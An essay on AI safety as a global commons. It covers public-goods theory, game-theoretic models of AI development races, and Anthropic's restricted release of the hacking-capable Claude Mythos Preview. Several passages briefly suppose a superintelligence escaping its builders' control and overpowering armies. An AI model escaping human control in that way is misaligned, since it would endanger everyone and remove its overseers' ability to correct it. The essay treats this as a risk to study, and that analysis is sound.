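# Advanced AI Governance as a Global Commons Problem: Defection by One Actor and the Case for Inclusive Multilateral Coordination

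## What it means to call AI safety a commons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these models, but the models affect people in every country. AI governance means the laws, international agreements, company rules and informal norms that shape how companies develop and release them. AI safety means preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. In recent years, some scholars, scientists and diplomats have argued that all countries share this safety, as they share the fish in the open ocean or a stable climate, and that one careless company or state could undermine it for everyone.

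People who call AI safety a commons usually also argue that countries should manage it together in a forum where all of them have a seat, which in practice means the United Nations. They may be right, but who needs to take part depends a good deal on which kind of shared resource AI safety resembles, because different kinds need different remedies. A fishery needs catch limits, for example, while a vaccine needs someone to pay for the research.

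### Four kinds of goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if a supplier can keep out people who do not pay or do not belong. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of goods. The examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions, some of them Chinese.

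| Kind of good | Does use leave less for others? | Can a supplier keep people out? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve that crosses a border |
| Club | No | Yes | A satellite network |
| Common | Yes | No | Fish stocks in the ocean |
| Public | No | No | A stable climate |

A good can move from one category in the grid to another. Broadcasters once could not stop anyone with an aerial from watching television, but cable later made it possible to charge viewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that exclusion depends on technology. AI models can move the other way, from excludable to non-excludable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn customers away, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them.

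Nobody can exclude others from a commons or a public good. A commons fails when people take too much from it, whereas a public good fails when they contribute too little.

### Overgrazing, free-riding and the people who avoid both

The best-known illustration of overuse comes from a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin, who described a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders graze cattle on it. One more cow earns its owner $100, but it leaves less grass for the other cattle, and the weight they lose costs the herders $150 in total, or $15 each. The owner still gains $85 and so adds the cow. The other nine herders each add a cow for the same reason, and everyone ends up $50 worse off than before.

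In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin later limited the claim to an "unmanaged" commons and described how restraint breaks down there. One user takes more than the others and gains an advantage. The users who had held back see that they are losing, and some of them start taking more too, before their competitors can.

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) examines why large groups contribute too little to shared benefits. A member who helps pay for such a benefit bears the full cost of the contribution but receives only a small share of what it adds. Because members can enjoy what others pay for without paying themselves, they free-ride, and if everyone does so, the benefit is never produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the importance of group size back to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can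 agree to drain a meadow because each knows that backing out would end the project, but a thousand cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Blomquist and colleagues find the same incentive in AI. A company pays for its safety work, but competitors and people in other countries get much of the benefit, so companies and governments will tend to invest too little.

Olson also described an exception, the privileged group, in which one or a few members gain so much from a shared good that they will supply it whatever the others do. Where this exception holds, the world doesn't need a grand agreement. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be in this position on AI safety, since a government could write and enforce strict standards for its own reasons and the rest of the world would benefit. They also warn that great powers acting separately may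 provoke one another into racing, which would undo some of that benefit.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, took a different approach to the problem. Economists had often modeled a commons as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. But unlike the prisoners, whom the police keep apart, herders and fishers can talk, watch one another and change the rules. Ostrom and colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources for the few with enough detail to compare. Among 44 groups of inshore fishers, none under government management, 33 had worked out rules on who could fish where. In laboratory games, letting the players talk reduced overuse. The prediction of overuse held up well, however, where users were strangers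 who could not communicate.

Ostrom used such cases to identify eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. The resource and its users have clear boundaries. Rules suit local conditions, and most users have a say in making them. Monitors answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offenses, and users can get disputes heard quickly and cheaply. Higher authorities respect the users' right to make rules. Where the resource is part of a larger system, management works in nested layers, from the village upward.

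It is less clear whether these lessons hold for the whole planet. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argued that they do, because the underlying logic is much the same at both scales. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, was more guarded. Stern examined the eight conditions for global resources and for the risks of new technologies, and found that most still apply but are much harder to meet, and that drawing boundaries makes little sense. Villagers who overfish go hungry themselves, but the damage to a global resource falls largely on outsiders, often people on another continent or not yet born. Villagers can also learn from a bad season, whereas nobody gets a second try once a species dies out. Stern therefore rewrote the condition about users having a say to include everyone with an interest in the resource and everyone affected by its decline.

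Frontier AI fits the comparison to a commons imperfectly. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but the companies developing frontier AI are few enough to know one another, so coordination should be easier. The harm, however, would spread as widely as that of climate change, and most of the people affected would have no part in developing the technology.

### What there is to use up

Safety knowledge, which is what people usually have in mind when they call AI safety a commons, is strictly a public good. When a laboratory publishes a better test for dangerous abilities in a model, other laboratories can use it without depriving the first of it. Blomquist and colleagues note that the inputs, by contrast, are both rivalrous and excludable. These inputs are computing power, research money and specialist staff.

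Official and scientific statements have applied the language of global public goods to AI loosely. Blomquist and colleagues compare four from 2024, each with a different emphasis. A meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice focused on technical safety measures. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, stressed scientific understanding. A Chinese report released in Shanghai emphasized the ability to govern, and a UN advisory body included all three, along with the means of development.

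A true commons needs a resource that can be used up. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a working paper for the United Nations University, proposes "society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster" as that resource and likens it to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The analogy shows how a public good and a commons can be two views of the same thing. A stable climate is a public good because one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's, while the atmosphere's remaining room for carbon dioxide is a commons because every ton emitted leaves less. Similarly, safety from AI disasters is a public good, and the commons is the world's margin for error, meaning how much risk and disruption it can absorb before disaster.

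Part of that margin does run down with use. Hausenloy and Dennis worry about humanity's capacity to adapt to rapid change, which is limited. A security team that spends the month repairing the damage from one release has less time for the next, and the same is true of regulators, courts and schools. Public trust probably runs down in a similar way. After a serious accident at one company, voters would be unlikely to distinguish carefully between that company and its more cautious rivals.

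Catastrophic risk is harder to treat as a commons. If the world had agreed on how much danger to tolerate, each developer's gamble would leave less room for the others. But nobody has set such a limit, and a gamble that succeeds doesn't visibly deplete anything, whereas catching a ton of cod leaves fewer fish. Protection against catastrophe is more like a public good such as a lighthouse, which serves every ship equally and which no shipowner wants to pay for. The commons label therefore fits adaptation and trust fairly well, but would fit catastrophic risk only if a limit were agreed. Even then, the risk would be hard to measure. Stern notes that users of a poorly understood resource are tempted to act as though the most optimistic estimate were true, and estimates of AI risk differ far more than estimates of fish stocks.

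Hausenloy and Dennis turn Ostrom's conditions into eight steps for AI. Monitoring would begin with the hardware used to train frontier models. Penalties would come from aligned national laws, so that a company breaking the rules could lose several large markets at once. The United States and China would have to come first because they have by far the most leverage, but there would also be a worldwide consultation on how much risk is acceptable. Hausenloy and Dennis want many more countries to have a say over frontier AI, but they advise against giving more people the means to build it, which they think would add to the danger. They would have the UN build norms and leave technical regulation to others.

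### Three difficulties with the framing

Calling AI safety everyone's responsibility can excuse those most responsible for it, which Blomquist and colleagues treat as a central tension. A handful of companies and governments make the decisions that matter, and the moral case for holding them to account is plain. Declaring that all humanity must protect a global good may obscure that case. Climate diplomacy offers a partial answer in the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties and some have heavier ones. For AI, the duties would have to differ very widely between countries.

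Safety research can overlap with capability research. Incident procedures, access controls, shutdown mechanisms and tests for harmful output are easy to separate from capability research and could be shared with anyone. But research on making a model reliably do what its developers intend also tends to make it more useful, and a better understanding of a model's inner workings can help people build a stronger one. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset will hesitate to share such results with a rival. Companies can also present ordinary product improvements as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing". So even if safety itself is a public good, states have reasons to withhold some of the tools that produce it, and a forum for sharing them would have to begin with the ones that are easy to separate from capability research.

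The remaining difficulty is fairness to poorer countries, which build little or no frontier AI but would still bear its risks. Safety rules written elsewhere could slow their access to the technology, just as they once feared that emissions limits would block their industrial growth. Blomquist and colleagues cite critics of climate governance who see its neutral-sounding frameworks as a way for powerful states to keep control. They doubt that a promise of abundance later will satisfy governments that have no say now. These concerns are a reason to use the public-good label carefully and one of the better arguments for giving those governments seats where the rules are written.

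### Sum, best effort and weakest link

Shared goods also differ in how contributions combine, and this matters more for AI than the choice between "commons" and "public good". The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett to advanced AI, and Blomquist and colleagues use a shorter version.

Some goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Cutting greenhouse gases is the usual example, since each country's reduction helps a little, wherever it happens. Blomquist and colleagues place the joint development of AI safety assessment standards in this category. Many parties have to contribute, and wide participation keeps developers from moving to places with looser rules.

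Other goods, called best-effort goods, need only one success. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. Basic technical advances, such as a method for proving mathematically that a system will stay within set bounds, work the same way. AI Impacts put the whole technical problem of controlling a very powerful AI in this category, but noted that a race could spoil the effort. Best-effort goods hardly need a universal forum, because one rich country or a small club can pay for them. The remaining questions are who shares the cost and who receives the result.

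A weakest-link good is only as strong as its least careful participant. Disease eradication is one example, since it fails if the disease survives in a single country. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to monitoring and basic safety wherever companies develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere. If ten developers each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a global disaster, the combined chance would be a little under 10 percent. If nine of them halved their risk while the tenth let its own rise to 20 percent, the combined chance would climb to about 24 percent. These numbers are invented, and real risks would not be independent or equal. A developer far behind the frontier cannot do much harm, however careless it is. The weakest link is therefore the least careful actor among those with dangerous capabilities, and that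 group grows as the technology spreads.

The same piece of safety work can change type between discovery and adoption. One good laboratory can discover a safeguard, but every developer of dangerous models has to install it before anyone gets the benefit, including the developer that finds it slow or expensive.

Another of Barrett's categories that bears on AI is mutual restraint, which covers goods that countries supply by not doing something. The standard example is the non-use of nuclear weapons. Writing about a future in which governments lead AI development, AI Impacts placed in this category the decision not to seize the benefits of advanced AI for one country alone, and saw restraint as the way to avoid a harmful race. Such restraint needs no cost-sharing but is hard to enforce, and Barrett's tools for it are treaties, customary law and norms.

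### The argument in three steps

The case for treating AI safety as a commons, and for governing it inclusively, comes down to this:

1. One defector can harm everyone, itself included.
2. Restraint therefore has to be joint.
3. Joint restraint has to include everyone who could defect or be harmed.

Defection here means departing from a restraint or safety practice that others keep or would keep, whether or not anyone has signed an agreement.

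The claim that one defector can harm everyone departs from the older theory. In Hardin's pasture, a single extra cow does almost no damage, and ruin comes when everyone adds one. Vilfredo Pareto, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with an early general statement of the problem, assumed that a lone defector harms the community very little and gains far more than its own share of the loss. The AI argument requires that a lone defector harm the community a great deal and lose more from that harm than it gains. A company might still defect from a restraint that protects it because it thinks the danger is remote, accepts a small chance of disaster for a large and likely profit, or expects a rival to take the risk anyway. Better evidence could help with the first motive, penalties with the second, and credible promises from the rival with the third, depending on how the gains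 and losses are arranged.

Shared harm justifies joint restraint only if no single actor can protect the world alone. One might be able to in a privileged group, where at least one member benefits enough from safety to provide it without the others' help, or through a best-effort defense that works even against a careless developer's model. If neither is available, a developer that is careful on its own falls behind careless competitors and leaves the danger roughly unchanged.

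The last step is to bring together those who could defect and those who could be harmed. For now, only a few companies and the governments over them could defect, and leaving one of them out could defeat the whole arrangement, but everyone could be harmed. The reasons for including everyone are fairness, the better compliance that Ostrom found among people who help make the rules, and the likelihood that more countries and companies will later have dangerous models of their own. Hausenloy and Dennis add that most UN members have no stake in the success of any particular laboratory, which leaves them freer to press for caution. Hume's meadow example is an argument against such a large group, because two neighbors can reach an agreement that a thousand cannot. Ostrom's nested layers offer a way to combine the two approaches, with a small group bargaining inside a larger body. But we cannot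 tell from theory whether the small group would accept the larger body's rules, or how strong the pull to defect is, even between two developers who both know the danger.

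## A race between two developers, worked through

Suppose two developers in different countries are racing to build an AI model far more powerful than any that exists. Each can either rush or be careful, which means testing the model thoroughly and holding it back until the results are good enough. The numbers here are invented. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40, since some of the benefits spill over. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 90 percent of the time.

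Rushing also raises the chance of a catastrophe, from 5 percent if both developers are careful to 20 percent if one rushes and 25 percent if both do. In a catastrophe, both prizes are lost and each developer loses a further amount, L, whichever of them caused it.

With L at 20, two careful developers can each expect 65.5. The race is worth 70 to each of them, halfway between 100 and 40. A 95 percent chance of getting 70 is worth 66.5, and the 5 percent chance of losing 20 subtracts 1. A developer that rushes while the other is careful wins nine times in ten, which makes the race worth 94 to it. Even with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, it can expect 71.2, more than it would get by being careful.

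| What the developer and its rival do | Developer's payoff if L = 20 | Developer's payoff if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| It rushes, the rival is careful | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| It is careful, the rival rushes | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Both rush | 47.5 | 27.5 |

At L = 20, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 47.5 instead of the 65.5 each would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 100, a developer's best choice is to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful (61.5 against 55.2) and to rush if it expects its rival to rush (27.5 against 16.8). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

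The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as L rises past 58. At that value, a developer with a careful rival expects the same payoff from rushing, 75.2 − 0.2L, as from being careful, 66.5 − 0.05L. Against a rival that is already rushing, being careful yields 36.8 − 0.2L and rushing yields 52.5 − 0.25L, which are equal at L = 314. Above 314, being careful is better whatever the rival does. The assurance range is wide because rushing adds 15 percentage points of risk when the rival is careful but only 5 when the rival is already rushing.

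In this example, defection always harms the rival but doesn't always harm the defector. At L = 20, a lone rusher gains 5.7 and its rival loses 32.7. The rusher ends up worse off only if the rival responds by rushing too, which leaves each of them 18 below where they started. At L = 100, the lone rusher loses 6.3 even if the rival stays careful. At either value of L, a lone rush raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 20 percent for everyone outside the race, though they have no prize to win.

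Nobody knows the true value of L, so each developer acts on its own estimate. Its estimate of the probability of catastrophe matters just as much. Suppose a developer trusts its engineers and thinks that rushing while its rival is careful would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to only 6 percent. Rushing would then be the better choice until L reached almost 2,200, so the developer could rush even if it sincerely agreed that a catastrophe would be immense.

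### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. People who want their country to race usually picture something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government that slows down hands the lead to its rival. Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and put survival first.

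On those assumptions, a rival that saw the project nearing completion would have reason to attack it, even at the risk of war. A country that won the race would also be in danger. If it lost control of a system able to overpower the armies of great powers, that system would threaten the country itself. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and democracy might not survive.

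Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table matches their text only if the second player's payoff is read first). With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement. The invented example requires more confidence that the rival will hold back, 63 percent at L = 100 and 21 percent at L = 200.

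They attribute the low requirement to the wide gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, but it depends more on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9.9, the gap would be the same and the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a country would need to be 91 percent sure that its rival would show restraint. So the case for light inspection requires that racing alone be nearly as bad as racing together. That is plausible if a lone racer faces attack and loss of control, but a government that expects a quick, safe victory will not believe it.

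Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, they will build it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of the loss as a variable, like L above. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. The paper's formulas give the same three outcomes as the invented example when the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. The states race if the loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6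 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust game, and above that both pause.

Unequal rivals may choose different policies. Suppose one state would win nine times in ten if both chose the same policy. If the harm from a catastrophe would be between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of winning, the formulas predict that the leader will pause and the laggard will race. Pausing slows the leader, which gives the laggard a better chance of winning. However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard will avoid the risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

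Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the loss as large, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Public concern is growing, but this is weak evidence of what the people directing a race believe, and the model depends on their beliefs.

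### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared loss does not deter anyone. Each player in Tan's model decides whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do) or to follow. If the first deployment goes wrong, leader and follower suffer the same loss, so it cancels out when a player compares the two payoffs. The same happens in the invented example if the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent whatever the developers do. The payoff from rushing is then 18 higher than the payoff from care, whether L is 20 or 20 million.

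The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following only at the moment when somebody is about to deploy. It leaves out the option of both developers waiting, even though more time for safety research makes deployment safer in Tan's own model. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, cooperation is stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan acknowledges that their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. Two developers can therefore hold back because L is large, but only while each believes that the other might wait.

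A larger loss from catastrophe can speed up a race. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's places extra value on winning, equal to the loss multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If it believes that its own system would be safe 90 percent of the time and its rival's only 80 percent, a loss of 100 adds 10 to the value of winning, and a loss of 1,000 adds 100. Both developers can reason this way at once. Those most worried about catastrophe may therefore be among the keenest to race, if they also believe their own system is safer.

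Tan proposes two remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the invented example, surprisingly little sharing is enough. With L at 20, suppose the winner gets 90 and the loser 50, instead of 100 and 40. A lone rusher can then expect 64.8, slightly less than the 65.5 from mutual care, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a related bargain that can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

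### Rivals, enmity and information

A race may have more than two entrants, and they may know little about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race. Each team starts with a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster.

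A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices leave no team able to gain by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies their formulas with a maximum capability of 2, so differences in skill can matter twice as much as differences in caution.

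| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes losing worse. More teams usually raise it too, since each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by neglecting safety. Surprisingly, making capabilities public can also raise the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a small gap between the top two teams is enough to make the winner dangerous, because the leader drops precautions to stay ahead.

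There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because a less capable team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

In this model, a team can never lose more from a disaster than the prize is worth, so the model excludes the large values of L that produced restraint above. It therefore describes how bad a race can get, but is a poor guide to whether the teams would race at all.

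Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In less decisive races, few states will cut corners because doing so barely improves their odds of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in highly decisive races, but safer in less decisive ones, because states often discover that they are too far apart for cutting corners to make much difference.

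The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues match this and three other cases to the model, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. Because these cases were chosen to illustrate the model, they cannot test it, but they make it harder to assume that secrecy is safe.

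Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs risky tests of its own. The more the loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety, the less both sides invest in precautions, because each can free-ride on the other's care. The loser's precautions matter to everyone wherever AI safety is a weakest-link good.

### A race that lasts for years

Developers release many models, and a rival can respond to each release. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper revised in November 2026, examines when the prospect of future rounds can sustain restraint. Dasdan calls a problem a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

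1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and advantage, and those who seek advantage harm the others.
3. Seeking advantage pays whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Some obstacle, such as the lack of a world government or the difficulty of monitoring, stands in the way of enforcing an agreement.

At L = 20, the invented race meets all the conditions on payoffs. At L = 100, it fails the third, because a developer no longer gains by rushing against a careful rival. Dasdan argues that AI development is a structural tragedy if the conditions on payoffs hold, and in this race that depends on L.

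Dasdan also proves that mutual defection can be the only stable outcome even if one of the players would rather cooperate. Suppose one developer believes that L is 20 and the other believes that it is 100. The first rushes whatever its rival does. The second would be careful if its rival were, but it can see that its rival will rush, so it rushes too. Given its own estimate of L, each would have preferred that both be careful. One developer with a low estimate of L is therefore enough to start a race, unless the other believes that L exceeds 314 and stays careful while its rival rushes.

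For repeated play, Dasdan considers a simple threat: both sides cooperate until an alarm reveals a defection, and then both defect forever. The threat works if, for each side,

(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × ψ × v.

Here G is the one-time gain from defecting while the other side cooperates, and v is the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection in each round. ψ is the chance that a defection is detected, and δ is how much a developer values the next round relative to the present one. At L = 20, G is 5.7 and v is 18. If detection is certain, cooperation holds as long as each developer values the next round at least 24 percent as much as the present one. If only one defection in ten is detected, the threshold rises to 76 percent.

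These requirements are modest, and they suggest that restraint need not fail even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the result assumes that there are no false alarms, and Dasdan has not measured δ or ψ for AI. The result also depends on there being another round. A developer that expects this year's race to decide the outcome permanently has little reason to fear later retaliation, and after a catastrophe there would be no later round for either developer.

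Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms that care only about their profits and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

When risk is low, both firms race. When risk is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable, but "pacing", in which the firms keep level with safety research, is stable. In between, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The slowdown makes development safer only briefly, and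 the firm loses its lead. Faster safety research, greater risk and more patient firms all favor pacing.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that speeds up in secret has a lead by the time its rival finds out, and since both can then race at the same top speed, the lead is permanent. So in part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could reveal their internal progress through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

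This advice is compatible with the finding that public information can make a race more dangerous, because the two models treat information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it reveals who is ahead in a race that has already begun, and a team can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use it to check whether a rival is still holding back, and can respond if it isn't. Openness would therefore help developers who have an agreement to protect, but without an agreement it could prompt two close rivals to speed up.

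### Do private and collective interests really diverge?

A participant in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, rejected the comparison with a tragedy of the commons. The participant argued that competition probably does speed up AI development, but not by enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. Developers bear much of the risk and receive much of the benefit, so they have good reason to avoid recklessness. Politicians may also have an incentive to slow AI down, because they can get the credit at home while the whole world shares the losses from the delay. The participant added that if AI companies wanted collective restraint, they would lobby for it internationally while developing AI as fast as they could in the meantime, and knew of no such lobbying.

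Sharing the risk is not enough to align the two interests. Both developers in the invented example bear the full L, and at L = 20 they still rush and lose 18 each, because a lone rusher counts its own share of the added danger and ignores its rival's. The gap widens when outsiders are included. If people elsewhere stood to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, they would lose 200 on average when both developers switched from care to rushing, compared with a combined 36 for the developers. The objection holds only when L is above 314. In the assurance game, care is also in a developer's own interest, but only if that developer trusts its rival.

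The point about delay is stronger. The payoff table counts no downside to care except its effect on who wins, but slower development also postpones medical advances, profits and AI's other possible benefits. If this delay reduced each developer's payoff by more than 18, then at L = 20 both would be better off if both rushed, and they would have no dilemma to solve. At L = 100, the reduction would have to exceed 34. Outsiders lose from delay as well, so including them doesn't automatically favor a slower pace. Whether the actual pace is too fast therefore depends on how the benefits lost by waiting compare with the danger that waiting removes, and game theory can't supply those figures.

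However, political pressure to slow down is a poor substitute for joint restraint. If a government slows only its own developer, that developer becomes the careful player facing a rusher, with a payoff of 32.8 at L = 20. The chance of catastrophe stays at 20 percent, compared with 5 percent if both developers were careful.

The proposed test has since produced some evidence against the objection. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people had signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game predict that companies still racing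 would publicly support joint restraint. Established companies might also support it because they want rules that keep out newcomers, as some critics have warned. Accepting burdensome inspections and limits would be better evidence of their motives than signing statements.

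## The hacking-capable models of 2026: one developer's choice, everyone's exposure

Computer security offers some evidence for the race model's assumption that one developer's choices can endanger everyone else. Banks, hospitals and power grids around the world run on the same few operating systems and much of the same free software, so an AI model that can break into one organization's computers can probably break into many others. In April 2026, one company had a model that it considered too good at hacking to release. By November, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model that was also good at hacking, though perhaps not as good.

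### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

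Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people less committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it let eleven other organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

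All eleven named partners are American. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, describes the program as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies", although the 40 other organizations also had access.

People elsewhere still benefited, because repairs made by Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux are a public good that users in every country can install. But outsiders had no say in which software was checked first, and a foreign bank or ministry outside the program could not use the model to check software it had written itself. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that a later version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to US organizations in September. If so, access to the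 strongest version still depended on nationality. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for which security teams can apply. It had suggested from the start that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to run the work.

### How big the jump was

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills a hacker needs, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to crash a program or take over a machine.

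The jump in exploiting flaws was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on this skill, into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was 2 to 3 months ahead of the trend. The two models had looked about equal in some earlier comparisons, partly because those used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

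The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to about two and a half times its 2025 level in April and more than three and a half times in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools.

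Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both save people time, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

Attackers need an exploit to take advantage of a flaw, but defenders can repair the flaw without building one. The defenders Anthropic left out could already search for flaws with other models, so withholding Mythos Preview kept more from attackers than from those defenders.

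### From a closed program to open weights

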